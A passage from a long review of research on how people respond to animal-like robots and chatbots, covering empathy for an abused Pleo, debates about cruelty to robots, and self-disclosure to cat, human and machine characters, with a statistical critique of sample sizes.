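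Older people have also become less keen on Pleo with use. Baisch and Kolling (2026), in *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks*, studied 29 people who lived in their own homes or in nursing homes. Most used the robot slightly less over time, though individuals differed a lot. By the end, participants scored lower on some measures of acceptance than at the start, especially those with little social support. Baisch and Kolling suggest that an artificial companion may make lonely people more aware of their loneliness. Disappointment could explain the result just as well, since people with little company may have hoped for more from the robot.

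Interest in a home robot can recover, though. *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* describes a study that placed 70 rabbit-like robots in people's homes for up to six months and questioned the users at six points. Their evaluations fell at first and later rose, which the paper attributes to familiarity. The average could also have risen because people who disliked the robot stopped answering. Unlike Pleo, the rabbit also served as a domestic assistant, so its users had a reason to keep it after the novelty wore off.

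### Videos of Pleo in distress

Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2012), in *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, showed participants one video of a person treating Pleo kindly and another of a person torturing it. Some participants had played with a Pleo for ten minutes beforehand, and the rest had never seen one. According to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, there were forty volunteers, and the Pleo in the videos purred and babbled when the person was affectionate and made crying and choking noises when the person abused it.

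The researchers measured how well participants' skin conducted electricity, which rises with sweating and so with arousal. They also asked participants how they felt and what they thought of the videos and the robot. The torture video produced more arousal, more negative feelings and fewer positive ones, and participants expressed concern for the robot. Playing with Pleo beforehand made no difference.

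Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Schulte and colleagues, in *Neural correlates of empathy towards robots*, then compared Pleo with a person in green clothes and a green box, both chosen to match the green robot. While having their brains scanned, fourteen people watched videos of someone treating each of the three affectionately or violently. The videos of the robot and the human produced similar activity in limbic structures, parts of the brain involved in emotion. But when the researchers compared only the violent videos, the activity suggested more concern for the human, according to W24's *Humans feel empathy for robots* (2013).

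A sample of fourteen people can miss real differences between responses to the robot and the human, so finding one is more informative than finding similarities elsewhere. Limbic structures are also active in many emotional states, so similar activity there does not establish that people felt the same thing. The box is a weak comparison because it cannot squirm or cry, so the experiment can't show whether people responded to Pleo's animal shape, its movements or its noises. Including a box that whimpered would have helped to separate these effects.

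People also disapprove of mistreating robots that don't look like animals. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, had participants rate 16 video clips of violence and abuse against either a human or a human-shaped robot. There was no significant difference in how immoral participants found the abuse, but when the victims fought back, participants judged the robot more harshly than the human. This suggests that they objected to what the attacker did but didn't think the robot was entitled to defend itself, which they might have thought if they had seen it fully as a victim.

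### Why distress is not attachment or belief

Many of the people who watched someone torture Pleo had never met it, so they could hardly have been attached to it. If attachment contributed to the distress, those who had played with a Pleo should have felt more of it, although ten minutes of play is very little time to form a bond. For *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socializing with a robot* (2019), researchers gave 26 people a small robot to take home for a week. Before and after that week, they scanned the participants' brains while they watched a human and a robot apparently feeling pain or pleasure from electrical stimulation. The researchers had expected the week together to make the brain's response to the robot's pain more like its response to the human's, but it did not.

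These experiments also didn't test for markers of attachment, such as whether participants missed the robot when it was taken away or wanted to hold it when they were frightened. The families who had put their Pleos away might well have been horrified to see someone choke one, just as most people would be horrified to see someone choke a stranger's dog.

People can also feel distress at Pleo's mistreatment without believing that it has a mind. They cry at animated films knowing that the characters are drawings. Crying and choking noises are unpleasant in themselves, and watching someone strangle a toy may be disturbing mainly because of what it suggests about the person. Skin conductance cannot distinguish among these reactions, since it rises with disgust, fear and excitement as well as pity.

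Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* reports that in Marieke Wieringa's doctoral research, people who mistreated a robot felt guiltier if it simulated distress, but became only slightly more inclined to believe that it was in pain. In one experiment, participants could shorten a boring task by shaking a robot for longer. Most were happy to shake a silent robot, but chose the boring task once the robot made pitiful sounds. They may have wanted to spare the robot, or just to avoid the noise.

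### Children and cruelty to a robot animal

Animal charities are interested in these reactions because they would like children to practise on robots and learn that animals have feelings. Voysey, Baillie and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of Animallike Affective Non-verbal Behavior on Children's Perceptions*, tested part of this idea with an animal-like robot that expressed emotion without words, as an animal might. Children who met the robot when it behaved this way credited it with significantly more mental abilities.

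Children who saw the robot as more social were less accepting of cruelty towards it, but children who credited it with more of a mind were not generally less accepting. Voysey and colleagues also found that children who gave moral reasons for thinking cruelty was unacceptable had rated the robot as more animate, or lifelike, than the others had.

These results suggest that a designer who wants children to be kind to a robot should make it good company and not just expressive. But the evidence is only correlational, and the researchers decided to compare reasons after seeing the data. A naturally gentle child might rate a robot as friendly and also object to anyone hitting it. The study also measured what children said, which was a poor guide to how the preschoolers treated AIBO and the plush dog.

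*Co-designing Zoomorphic Robot Concepts for Animal Welfare Education* (2025) describes two workshops the same group held to explore what a teaching robot should be like, one with 11 educators from the Scottish Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals and one with 24 children aged 8 to 11. The charity cannot bring live animals to its classes because of stress to the animals, hygiene and the risk of bites. It had already used a robot kit that children built and programmed. The children enjoyed the kit, but it did not look or behave much like an animal, and the educators struggled to keep the groups focused on animal minds.

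The workshops pointed to a furry, natural-looking robot whose face and tail show how it feels. Just as importantly, it should react badly when a child mistreats it. This is sensible, since a robot cat that purrs while a child pulls its tail would teach a dangerous lesson about cats. But the charity wants children to be kind to animals. Making them less accepting of cruelty to a robot would help only if they carried that attitude over to animals, so a fair test would have to measure how they treat real pets some weeks later.

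### Darling on cruelty and character

Suppose a furry robot cat yowls and limps when someone kicks it but feels nothing. Has that person done anything wrong, apart from damaging property?

Kate Darling, a researcher at MIT who studies how people treat robots, thinks the answer may be yes. In 2013 she helped run a workshop in which groups of people named Pleos and played with them for about an hour. The organisers then told them to destroy the robots. The participants refused until the organisers threatened to destroy every Pleo unless somebody took a hatchet to one. One man then did so. The workshop was not a controlled experiment. The participants were watching one another, and few people want to be the one who destroys a robot in front of others. Still, the workshop extends the video results to people who were told to do the harm themselves.

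Darling's moral argument in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* adapts Immanuel Kant's view that people should not be cruel to animals because it hardens them towards other people. Mistreating a sufficiently lifelike robot might do the same. The argument doesn't require the robot to feel anything, so it applies to the robot cat. It does depend on the factual claim that kicking the robot makes someone more callous towards living things, which the experiments with Pleo do not test. They show that most people recoil from hurting such a robot. Overriding that reaction every day might weaken it, or people might learn to feel it only for real animals, as people who watch violent films seem able to reserve their reaction for real violence. Even if people who kick robot cats turned out to be crueller than average, the kicking might not be the cause, because they might already have been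 cruel.

The argument is also about habits, so it is a weak objection to a single kick. An engineer who kicks the cat to test its balance has not become a worse person. A man who kicks it every evening to hear it yowl is more worrying, mainly because he enjoys the sound.

In *The New Breed* (2021), Darling proposes more broadly that people should think of robots as they think of animals, not humans. People have long used animals for work and company without expecting them to replace other people, and they have worked out who is responsible when an animal hurts someone. This model suits the robot cat quite well. Its owner can be fond of it without regarding it as a substitute for friends, and nobody will blame the cat if it trips a visitor. Darling also points out that people have never protected animals consistently. They tend to favour the species they find appealing, and she expects them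 to treat robots the same way. Her prediction is plausible, but this preference is a poor justification for protecting the robot cat, because favouring attractive animals over equally sensitive ugly ones looks like a mistake.

### Johnson and Verdicchio's reply

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, in *Why Robots Should Not Be Treated Like Animals* (2018), object that the comparison leaves out the most important fact about animals, that they can suffer. A living cat has a claim not to be kicked because kicking hurts it, and the robot cat has no such claim even if it limps convincingly. This seems to settle that kicking the robot does not wrong it, and Darling's argument about character is compatible with that conclusion. Many AIBO owners also seem to have loved their robots without thinking that the robots had rights.

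Johnson and Verdicchio also use the point against the argument about character. People who are cruel to animals cause real suffering, and it is not obvious that hitting a machine that cannot suffer trains anyone to cause real suffering. This is persuasive for an adult who knows what the robot cat is, but much less so for a four-year-old who thinks the cat is alive. When she kicks it, she is trying to hurt a cat, and her failure makes little difference to what she is learning. Adults are an intermediate case, since Wieringa's participants felt guilty about mistreating a robot even though most presumably knew it felt nothing. The effect of cruelty on the person who commits it depends on what they believe and feel, as well as on whether the robot can suffer.

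So the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Johnson and Verdicchio are right that people owe the robot cat nothing. Darling could still be right that some people should not kick it, but she would need evidence about those people.

### Schwitzgebel on matching looks to moral status

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel advises designers instead of users. In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025), he and Jeff Sebo argue that an artificial system should evoke emotional reactions that fit its capacities and moral status. A design can fail by evoking reactions that are too strong, too weak, or of the wrong kind. A robot that could suffer but looked like a filing cabinet would be as badly designed as one that screamed but could not suffer.

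By this standard the robot cat invites too much pity. It yowls and limps like an injured animal, but nothing in it deserves pity. People act on pity, even when it is misplaced. Wieringa's participants put up with a dull task when a robot whimpered, which is a minor burden, but an owner might spend money she needs or neglect someone who really is in pain. Wieringa warns that companies could exploit such compassion. A company would be doing so if it charged for the robot cat's "treatment" after every fall.

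Strictly applied, the policy would require the manufacturer to remove the purr as well as the yowl, because the purr suggests contentment that isn't there. But banning every false sign of feeling would rule out most robot pets, along with much harmless pretending. People enjoy being fond of things, and Schwitzgebel and Sebo recognise that the policy can conflict with users' freedom to respond as they like. A more moderate version would allow the purr and drop the yowl, because a purr rarely leads anyone to give up something important. Visible joints, like AIBO's, would also help remind an owner that she is holding a robot, though they would do little for someone with severe dementia.

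This moderate version conflicts with what the Scottish educators need, since their robot has to seem hurt when a child treats it badly. One way to resolve this is to judge the reaction by its purpose. In a lesson, the robot stands in for a living cat, so distress is the right reaction. The teacher can say so, and can explain afterwards that the robot felt nothing. If a child gets the same robot for her birthday, her parents would have to explain this, and if they don't, she may spend the evening comforting it.

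## Pepper with cat ears: experiments that compare animal, human and machine characters

In October 2021, visitors to a science festival in Utrecht could sit in one of three booths and talk about the pandemic with Pepper, a humanoid robot from SoftBank Robotics. Each booth had its own Pepper, and one of them wore cat ears. In *Self-Disclosure to a Robot "In-the-Wild"*, Neerincx, Edens and colleagues (2022) gave one robot an animal character, one a human character and one a machine character to see whether people would tell one of them more than the others.

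This experiment comes much closer to comparing the woman with the cat than the studies of AIBO, Paro and Pleo do, because every booth had the same machine and all three characters spoke and asked the same questions.

### Three characters for one robot

The researchers built each character out of a prop, some gestures and sounds, a voice and a story:

| | Animal | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
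| Prop | Black cat-ear hair clips | Red tie | None |
| Gestures | Begging, looking around, tilting its head | Waving, looking around, scratching its head | Blinking, moving its head and arms stiffly |
| Sound | Purring | "Hmmm" | Bleeping |
| Voice | High, normal speed | Normal pitch, slow | Low, slow |
| Story | It disturbed an online work meeting by playing | It made an appointment for the wrong time | It could not clean because its battery was empty |

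The robot told its story first, because people often disclose more to someone who has just disclosed something to them. It then asked five questions about the visitor's opinion of the government's vaccination policy, any health problems due to the virus, how worried the visitor had been, extra pressure at work or home, and which social gatherings had been most bothersome. A hidden operator chose one of four stock replies to each answer, such as "Thanks for your answer! Let's go to the next question," and none of the characters could ask a follow-up question.

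Eighty visitors took part, 26 with the animal, 28 with the human and 26 with the machine. Neerincx and colleagues measured disclosure by counting the visitor's words and timing the conversation. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets:

| | Animal | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words spoken by the visitor (18 people) | 110 (61) | 88 (37) | 98 (60) |
| Length of conversation in minutes (44 people) | 3:30 (0:29) | 3:44 (0:38) | 3:45 (0:27) |

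Neither measure differed significantly between the characters. Visitors used the most words with the animal but had the shortest conversations with it. The conversations may have been shorter because the animal spoke at normal speed while the other two spoke slowly, so it would have finished the same script sooner. Visitors also often sat in silence while they thought, and the researchers doubt that duration is a good measure of disclosure.

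Word count is a better measure but still a crude one. Visitors said most about vaccination policy, averaging 29 words, and least about pressure at work or home, averaging 12. But 51 people the researchers had surveyed online judged questions about attitudes and opinions to be the least revealing kind.

### The visitors did not see an animal

After the conversation, visitors rated how animal-like, human-like and robot-like Pepper had been, from 1 to 7. This manipulation check failed because the median ratings were identical for all three characters, including the one with cat ears: 2 for animal-likeness, 5 for human-likeness and 7 for robot-likeness.

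This is not very surprising, because Pepper still had a human-shaped body despite the hair clips and spoke fluent Dutch about vaccination policy. The festival was also so loud that some visitors had to ask the robot to repeat its questions, so they could easily have missed a purr. Neerincx and colleagues concede that Pepper may be a poor basis for an animal character.

The failed check makes the result on disclosure very hard to interpret. Perhaps people tell an animal character no more than a human one, or perhaps they would have told an animal more, but the visitors in Utrecht didn't think they had met one. A median can hide a few visitors who did see a cat, and purring might relax someone who wouldn't call the robot animal-like, but these possibilities weaken the objection only slightly.

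### How large a difference the study could detect

The experiment would have needed a much larger sample even if the cat character had been convincing. Technical problems with the filming left only 44 conversations for the analysis of time. The researchers transcribed six conversations per character, so the word counts come from 18 people.

The losses also seem to have been uneven. The average over all 44 conversations was 3:36, much closer to the animal's average than to the other two. If these figures are right, about 26 of the 44 people had talked to the animal, which would be everyone in its group. The other 18 or so would be only a third of the visitors to the other booths. Each booth had its own camera, so a fault in one or two cameras could have caused the uneven losses.

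The gap between the animal and the human was 22 words, or about 0.44 standard deviations (the two groups' combined standard deviation is about 50 words). This is not trivial, given that Paro's advantage over usual care in the Queensland trial was only 0.20 for pleasure.

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. For two equal groups, a standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each:

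n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.44² ≈ 81

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a true difference. A study would therefore need roughly 80 people per group, but this one had six, which gave it only about an 11% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.44 standard deviations. To give the study an 80% chance, the difference would have had to be about 1.8 standard deviations, or 90 words, which would mean that people said twice as much to the cat as to the human. Even if every recording had survived, the chance of detecting a difference of 0.44 would have been about one in three.

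Based on the published averages, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 43 fewer words with the animal to 87 more. The study is therefore compatible with a large advantage for the animal, a fairly large disadvantage, or no difference. The 22-word gap is not evidence that the animal did even slightly better, because one more talkative person in a group of six could produce most of it.

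### Closeness without more disclosure

A virtual body is easier to change than a robot's. In *Investigation of How Animal Avatar Affects Users' Self-Disclosure and Subjective Responses*, Ichikawa, Ihara and Kawaguchi (2023) had 20 students introduce themselves to a stranger in virtual reality. The student and the stranger both appeared as the same realistic Labrador in one condition and as the same human figure in the other. The dogs were about as large as the humans, and their heads, forelegs and mouths followed the movements and voice of the person controlling them.

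Using dog avatars did not significantly change the number of personal facts, thoughts and feelings in the students' introductions (p = 0.40) or their own ratings of how openly they had spoken (p = 0.36). The researchers had expected the dogs to encourage disclosure, partly because earlier studies had found that people disclose more through avatars that don't look like them. The students did feel significantly closer to the stranger when both were dogs (p = 0.003), a result that would remain significant after correcting for the paper's seven comparisons. The only other significant result, that students found their own avatar more attractive as a dog (p = 0.011), would not remain significant after that correction.

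So an animal form may make people feel closer to someone without making them say more. This is only a hint, because the stranger was one of the experimenters, using software to disguise his voice, rather than an artificial companion. If someone confides in a cat because it can't judge her, that reason doesn't apply to a man who appears as a Labrador.

The experiment also changed both partners' bodies at once, so the closeness could have come from seeing a dog, from being one, or from the partners looking alike. Being a dog seems the least likely cause, because several students paid no attention to their own appearance and one forgot about being a dog. Everyone who used the dog avatar had said beforehand that they liked dogs. The students also came from the researchers' own laboratory and might well have guessed what the experiment was about.

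The paper states that each student experienced both conditions, which would let the researchers compare each student's responses in the two. But most of the statistical tests are meant for separate groups, and their degrees of freedom, between 13 and 18, fit two groups of ten. If the students did use both avatars, the tests lost much of the advantage of that design. If each used only one, each average comes from ten people, and the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in disclosure.

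Ichikawa and colleagues also asked how trustworthy the stranger was, but dropped the scale because answers to its questions were not consistent enough with one another. The conversation lasted about five minutes, and the stranger mostly nodded and gave noncommittal replies, so the students had little basis for an opinion.

### When different robots play different games

Researchers can avoid the problem of the unconvincing cat by using robots that already look different from one another. Barco, de Jong and colleagues did this in *Robot Morphology and Children's Perception of Social Robots* (2020), with 35 children aged 7 to 14 at a festival in Rotterdam. Each child spent five minutes with the small humanoid Nao, the dinosaur Pleo or the cartoon-like Cozmo, then answered questions about that robot before playing with the other two.

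Nao scored higher than Pleo on all three reliable measures, each on a five-point scale. Children attributed more human traits to Nao (3.84, compared with 3.07), felt more strongly that they were in the company of someone (3.17, compared with 1.92), and thought it more similar to themselves (2.32, compared with 1.67). The difference in human traits was significant only after statistical adjustment for age, sex and other factors. The robots did not differ in how alive they seemed, but the scale for this was too unreliable to show much.

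This comparison doesn't show that children respond better to a humanoid than to an animal, because the robots were used for different activities. Nao played a guessing game with the children while a hidden person controlled it. With Pleo and Cozmo, the children had a sheet of suggestions and had to amuse themselves. A robot that plays a game with a child will seem like better company whether it looks like a person or a dinosaur. But the task can't explain everything, because Cozmo scored as high as Nao for similarity even though children also had to find their own way of playing with it.

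Barco and colleagues acknowledge the difference in tasks and point out that the questions are biased towards human characteristics. Asking whether a robot is similar to the child favours Nao, which has two arms and two legs. The Godspeed questionnaires have a similar bias. The study also did not measure disclosure, trust or attachment, and a child can want to take a dinosaur home even if she thinks it is nothing like her.

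### What touch and a body add

People also cuddle robot animals, which they don't do with most humanoids. Masahiro Shiomi's team in Kyoto built Moffuly, a talking teddy bear two metres tall with motors in its elbows, to find out whether a hug makes people share more about themselves. Moffuly introduced itself as looking like a bear but preferring electricity to honey, then asked people to talk about themselves. A hidden operator chose its replies.

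In *A Robot that Encourages Self-Disclosure by Hug*, Shiomi, Nakata and colleagues compared 16 people who hugged the bear and got a hug back with 16 who only talked to it. After ten minutes, participants could leave or stay for up to ten more. Those who got a hug stayed significantly longer and devoted a larger share of the conversation to personal matters, but they did not like the robot significantly more.

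An extended version of the study, *Robot reciprocation of hugs increases both interacting times and self-disclosures*, has 48 participants and adds a third group, who hugged the bear but got no hug in return. This group disclosed no more than the people who had only talked, so the bear's returned hug made the difference. But in the first ten minutes, which everyone completed, the share of personal conversation did not differ significantly between the groups. The extra disclosure seems to have come mostly in the extra time, so a returned hug may lead people to talk about themselves by keeping them there longer.

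People who stay longer don't always disclose more. One man spent his second session in the bear's arms, with his back to it and his eyes closed, and said nothing until the session ended. He enjoyed himself, but measuring disclosure by the length of the visit would have wrongly placed him among the most forthcoming.

Participants in both versions of the Moffuly experiment met the same bear, so it cannot show whether an animal form encourages disclosure. It does show that an effect of touch could easily be mistaken for an effect of form. If people told a furry robot cat more than they told a plastic humanoid, it might be because they had the cat on their laps.

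Another question is whether the listener needs a body at all. Laban, George and colleagues (2020), in *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech*, ran three experiments in which each participant answered questions from a person, from Nao and from a Google voice assistant, in random order. The questions covered matters such as money, family and health. All three listeners followed the same script, and the person kept quiet while the participant answered. The experimenter, who was also the human listener, secretly controlled both machines, but participants thought that these worked by themselves. The average answer had this many words:

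| Experiment | Participants | Person | Nao | Voice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 132 | 97 | 90 |
| 2 | 27 | 89 | 46 | 47 |
| 3 | 61 | 127 | 86 | 85 |

People said more to the person than to either machine, and the difference was statistically significant in the second and third experiments. They said almost the same amount to Nao and the voice assistant, although they consistently thought Nao more capable of feeling. In the largest experiment, the 95% interval for the difference between the two machines extended about 23 words in either direction, so a humanoid body could still matter somewhat. But believing that a listener has more of a mind evidently does not lead people to say much more to it.

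In the second experiment, participants reported disclosing more to Nao than to the voice assistant (3.87 and 2.97 on a seven-point scale), though they had used almost the same number of words with each. They may have told Nao more intimate things, or talking to it may just have felt more like confiding because the robot was looking at them. This is a good reason not to rely on questionnaires alone.

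These results count against the theory that people hold back because they fear judgment, since participants said most to the human, the only listener who could judge them, but they don't rule it out. People may have given the human longer answers out of politeness, because they worry less about being curt with a loudspeaker. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* mentions another study in which people felt less tense with a robot than with a person, so people may be more at ease with a machine even when they say less to it.

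Chiang, Laban and colleagues (2025) later reanalysed the recordings in *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics to a Human, a Robot*. They used software to group the answers by meaning and checked whether any group contained more answers to the person, to Nao or to the voice assistant. They found no significant differences and concluded that people keep to much the same themes whoever is listening.

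That conclusion is stronger than the data support, because the participants didn't choose the themes. In the first experiment, the listeners asked about academic assessment, student finances and the balance between university and life. The software then grouped the answers into lecturers' feedback, money and university life. Since the questions were assigned to listeners at random, the themes would have been spread roughly evenly across the listeners whatever people felt about Nao. To find out whether people bring different subjects to different listeners, researchers would have to let participants choose what to talk about.

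### Animal-likeness and the uncanny valley

Krueger and colleagues recommended dog-like robots partly because robots that aren't designed to look human can't fall into the uncanny valley. But animal-like robots may have an uncanny valley of their own. Löffler and colleagues (2020) found that people preferred robots that looked either very much like an animal or hardly like one to those in between.

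*The uncanny valley of a virtual animal* reports an online study in which 163 people rated six designs of a virtual animal for qualities such as familiarity, naturalness and attractiveness. An uncanny valley appeared in some of these ratings but not in others. Both studies concern how people judge an animal's appearance, and neither tested whether people would confide less in an eerie robot cat. They do suggest that the choice between fur and visible joints matters in an animal design. Paro's convincing fur and the first AIBO's undisguised plastic might both be safer than a compromise between the two. Pepper with cat ears is arguably the worst kind of compromise, though there is no sign that visitors found the ears creepy.

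People might trust a companion less if it seems eerie. Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, reviewed 53 studies on eeriness and trust in robots, chatbots and virtual characters. Eeriness reduced trust in many of them and had no significant effect in others. Some were inconclusive because their characters did not produce an uncanny valley, a problem Neerincx and colleagues also had with their cat.

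Most of the studies used still pictures or imaginary situations, and most measured trust by asking people about it. But what people say about trust can differ from what they do. Alipour and colleagues describe an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people reported more trust in an adviser that looked more human, but only the quality of the advice affected whether they followed it. If the same holds for animals, a robot cat might score badly on a trust questionnaire, yet people might follow its advice just as often if the advice was good.

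According to the review, a proper test of the valley needs characters at three or more levels of human-likeness, preferably at least five, and people must rate how human each one looks and how eerie it feels. Comparing one cat with one woman can't reveal a valley, because any two points lie on a straight line.

### What people tell real dogs

The belief that people will confide in an animal character comes largely from studies of living animals. In the Spanish study *The Value of Companion Dogs as a Source of Social Support*, 69.6% of dog owners said that at least once a week they told their dog things they told nobody else. The paper also summarises an earlier comparison of dogs with human confidants, in which owners were more willing to talk to the dog about depression, jealousy, anxiety, apathy and fear, and the dog's role as a confidant resembled that of a partner.

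These are owners' reports about dogs they have lived with, often for years, so we can learn little from them about a first meeting with a robot. Talking to a dog can also be a way of thinking aloud. An owner who says "I can't face work today" while filling the bowl has told the dog something personal, but might have said the same thing in an empty kitchen. Still, owners report doing this so often that the dog probably makes some difference.

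People rarely ask their pets for advice. In *Dogs and cats as sources of companionship and emotional support*, a study of vulnerable pet owners, only five participants named a dog as a source of advice, and four of them named nobody else. Many people therefore confide in a pet whose competence they don't trust at all, but they can rely on it never to repeat what it hears. A robot cat with a microphone and an internet connection is not as discreet as a real pet, though it may look it.

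An animal may also help people confide in somebody else. Ichikawa and colleagues cite a dissertation by Marivic Dizon on young people exposed to violence in their communities, who disclosed more to their interviewer in psychological interviews when a rabbit was present. If this effect is real, a robot animal might do more good alongside a therapist than in place of one. An experiment like the one in Utrecht would not detect this effect.

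The comparison with living dogs fails most clearly when the animal character can speak. Some people find it easy to talk to a dog because it understands nothing, but that gives them no reason to prefer a talking cat to a talking woman.

### A better experiment

Researchers could test the animal form properly, though this would cost far more than a weekend study at a festival. They would start by giving the same robot cat, human and plain machine skins. Several teams have tried a cheaper method, giving one chatbot different pictures and labels, but this can't test touch. The skins should all feel equally soft, or researchers will credit fur with an effect that any pleasant surface would have.

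Before the main study, a separate group of people would rate the skins. Most of them should see the cat as an animal and the human as a human, which is the step that failed in Utrecht. They should also find the two about equally cute and equally well made. *The prevalence and potential problem of cuteness* examines how often robot dogs have the features of babies. Comparing a big-eyed kitten with a stern adult face would test cuteness instead of species. Using several animals and several humans would help, since people might otherwise be reacting to one particular cat.

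The character's story is harder to hold constant. A cat sounds absurd describing how it scheduled a meeting, but if it describes chasing a ball instead, its story no longer matches the human's. What a character says about itself can affect how people respond. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), people working with a robot that did not look human disclosed more when it said less about itself, the opposite of what the researchers had expected from earlier studies. The simplest solution is to have every character say nothing about itself. A more informative design would cross character type and story, so that some people meet a cat with a human's story and others meet a human with a cat's.

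Speech should be varied in the same way, with half the participants getting a companion that talks and half getting one that only moves and makes sounds. If people confide in animals because animals can't understand them, the cat's advantage should appear when it doesn't talk and shrink when it does. If the animal shape puts people at ease, the advantage should remain when the cat talks.

For disclosure, participants would choose some of the topics, and raters who don't know which character was listening would judge how intimate each transcript is. For trust, the companion would give advice of varying quality, which participants could follow or ignore at a small loss to themselves. They would also answer separate questions about whether they thought the companion was competent and whether they thought it meant well.

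About 80 people per group would be enough if the true difference were 0.44 standard deviations. But the 0.44 estimate comes from 12 people and could be badly wrong, so it would be wiser to base the sample size on the smallest difference worth detecting. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, or about ten words in the Utrecht conversations, would take some 390 people per group. Comparing all three characters with one another and correcting for the extra tests would take about 110 per group even for a difference of 0.44.

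If every participant met both the cat and the human character, the experiment would need far fewer people, because talkative participants would be talkative with both. But meeting both would also encourage participants to compare them, as the students in Alabama probably did with aibo and the Labradors. Separate groups are safer, at least for the first meeting.

A large sample would also make a null result informative. With 80 people per group and no difference between the averages, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 0.3 standard deviations, or 16 words, in either direction. This would rule out the large effects that the Utrecht study could not.

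These experiments would measure attachment only if people kept the companion for a while. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* summarises an earlier experiment in which people talked to a robot ten times over five weeks and told it more over time. A single session can miss even that change. To test attachment, participants would take the companion home for some weeks and record when they turned to it, particularly on bad days. The researchers would then take it away, offer an identical one, and see who asked for the old one back.

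## Chatbots with animal voices, drawn faces and human labels

In a text chatbot, an animal persona consists of a picture, a name and a way of writing. The software still answers in fluent human sentences about whatever the user brings up, which may make the animal hard to believe in. Visitors in Utrecht did not see the robot Pepper as an animal when it had cat ears, and a text chatbot cannot make animal sounds such as purring.

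### A chatbot that tells a horse's story

Li, Patwari and Lee (2025), in *Wild Narratives*, tested whether talking to an animal character makes people care more about animals. Their chatbot described how a horse learns to wear a bit and saddle and to carry people, a story inspired by Anna Sewell's novel *Black Beauty*. The researchers scripted the story, and the language model GPT-4 replied to whatever participants typed freely. Each of 240 mostly young adults talked to one of eight versions, which combined three features that could be on or off:

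- emotional wording: the horse said it felt restless and badly wanted to get rid of the bit, instead of just "It could not be removed"
- emojis of a horse's face, such as a smiling, crying or bandaged one
- a horse's name and photograph ("Strider") instead of a robot picture and the name "Horse Bot"

The table compares average scores with and without each feature, on five-point scales. A dash means that the feature had no significant effect.

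| Outcome | Emotional wording | Horse emojis | Horse name and photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling for the chatbot (sympathetic, moved and so on) | 3.63 vs 3.20 | – | – |
| Seeing things from the chatbot's point of view | 4.12 vs 3.92 | 3.92 vs 4.13 | – |
| Attitudes towards real horses | – | – | – |
| Willingness to sign a petition about riding equipment | 3.93 vs 3.66 | – | – |

Emotional wording helped most, raising feeling by about 0.44 standard deviations. Its effect on the petition was only just significant, and nobody signed anything. The emojis made it slightly harder for people to take the horse's point of view. This may be because a cartoon face made a story about pain seem less serious, as a few participants said.

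All eight versions told the story in the first person, so the experiment can't measure the effect of first-person narration, although the paper credits it with making the chatbot seem more like an animal. The experiment also lacked a control group that heard nothing about horses, and a version in which a human character, such as a groom, described the same training. The abstract's claim that animal chatbots improve attitudes towards animals is therefore too strong.

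Only 66 of 240 participants thought of the chatbot as at least partly a horse. When Li and colleagues asked whether it had been more like a horse, a human or a robot, 86 people chose only the robot, 82 only the human and 54 only the horse, while 12 included the horse in a mixed answer. Nearly everyone could pick out the chatbot's name from a list afterwards, so they had noticed the character, whereas some visitors in Utrecht may have overlooked theirs.

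Emotional wording increased empathy the most, but it also weakened the animal character by making people more likely to call the chatbot human. About a third of the people given this wording said the chatbot talked just like a person, and one remarked that "The only difference is in the context of being a horse."

People who saw the chatbot as a horse felt more for it than those who saw it as a robot (3.57 vs. 3.07), had better attitudes towards real horses (3.83 vs. 3.53) and were more willing to sign the petition (4.07 vs. 3.58). They did not differ significantly from those who saw it as a human. But the researchers could not assign people to see a horse, and someone who already likes horses may find it easier to imagine one talking and would also be more willing to sign.

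None of these questions measured attachment. The empathy questions were about the chatbot, and the attitude and petition questions were about real horses. Like the videos of Pleo, Strider's story appeals to pity, which is closer to caregiving than to seeking comfort.

### Faces in the chat window

In *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?*, Stock, Schlögl and Groth (2023) changed only the chatbot's picture and measured what people told it. The chatbot appeared as a slightly stylised photo of a woman (60 people), a drawing of a robot (66) or no figure (52). The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the study describes the last version as a filled circle. All three versions asked identically worded questions. Four were open: what participants liked doing with those closest to them, what they disliked about their looks, what scared them most, and why they loved a particular person.

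The picture affected answers to only one of the four questions, the one about people's greatest fear. People wrote more to the woman than to the robot (p = 0.024) or the circle (p = 0.034), and raters judged their answers to the woman more revealing (p = 0.002 and p = 0.035). Four questions, two measures and three pairs of pictures allow 24 comparisons, and only the p-value of 0.002 is low enough to be convincing after correcting for that many. Ten people left a question blank or dodged it with the robot, compared with six for each of the other pictures, but that difference is too small to mean much.

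People who talked to the woman also reported giving up their seat to strangers more often than those who talked to the circle. Stock and colleagues list this among their findings on disclosure, but the woman's face may have made people less frank about their manners, because someone who wants to make a good impression claims more good deeds.

Earlier studies also had mixed results. Chen, Li and Ham (2024), in *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues*, list some in which people disclosed less to a human-like face, some in which they disclosed more, and one in which the picture made no difference. They count Stock's study among those that favour the human face, although the effect was mostly confined to one question.

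Chen and colleagues then varied the picture and the writing style together. They showed 248 people in China a video of someone with insomnia chatting with a chatbot. The chatbot appeared as either an animated human or a robot, and wrote in either a human or a mechanical style. The human style asked "Are you feeling upset due to insomnia?" where the mechanical one wrote "Question confirmation: insomnia made you upset?" Participants imagined themselves in the conversation and rated how willing they would be to tell the chatbot various things, from their taste in music to their longest relationship. The average ratings, out of seven, were:

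| | Human picture | Robot picture |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing style | 5.36 | 5.08 |
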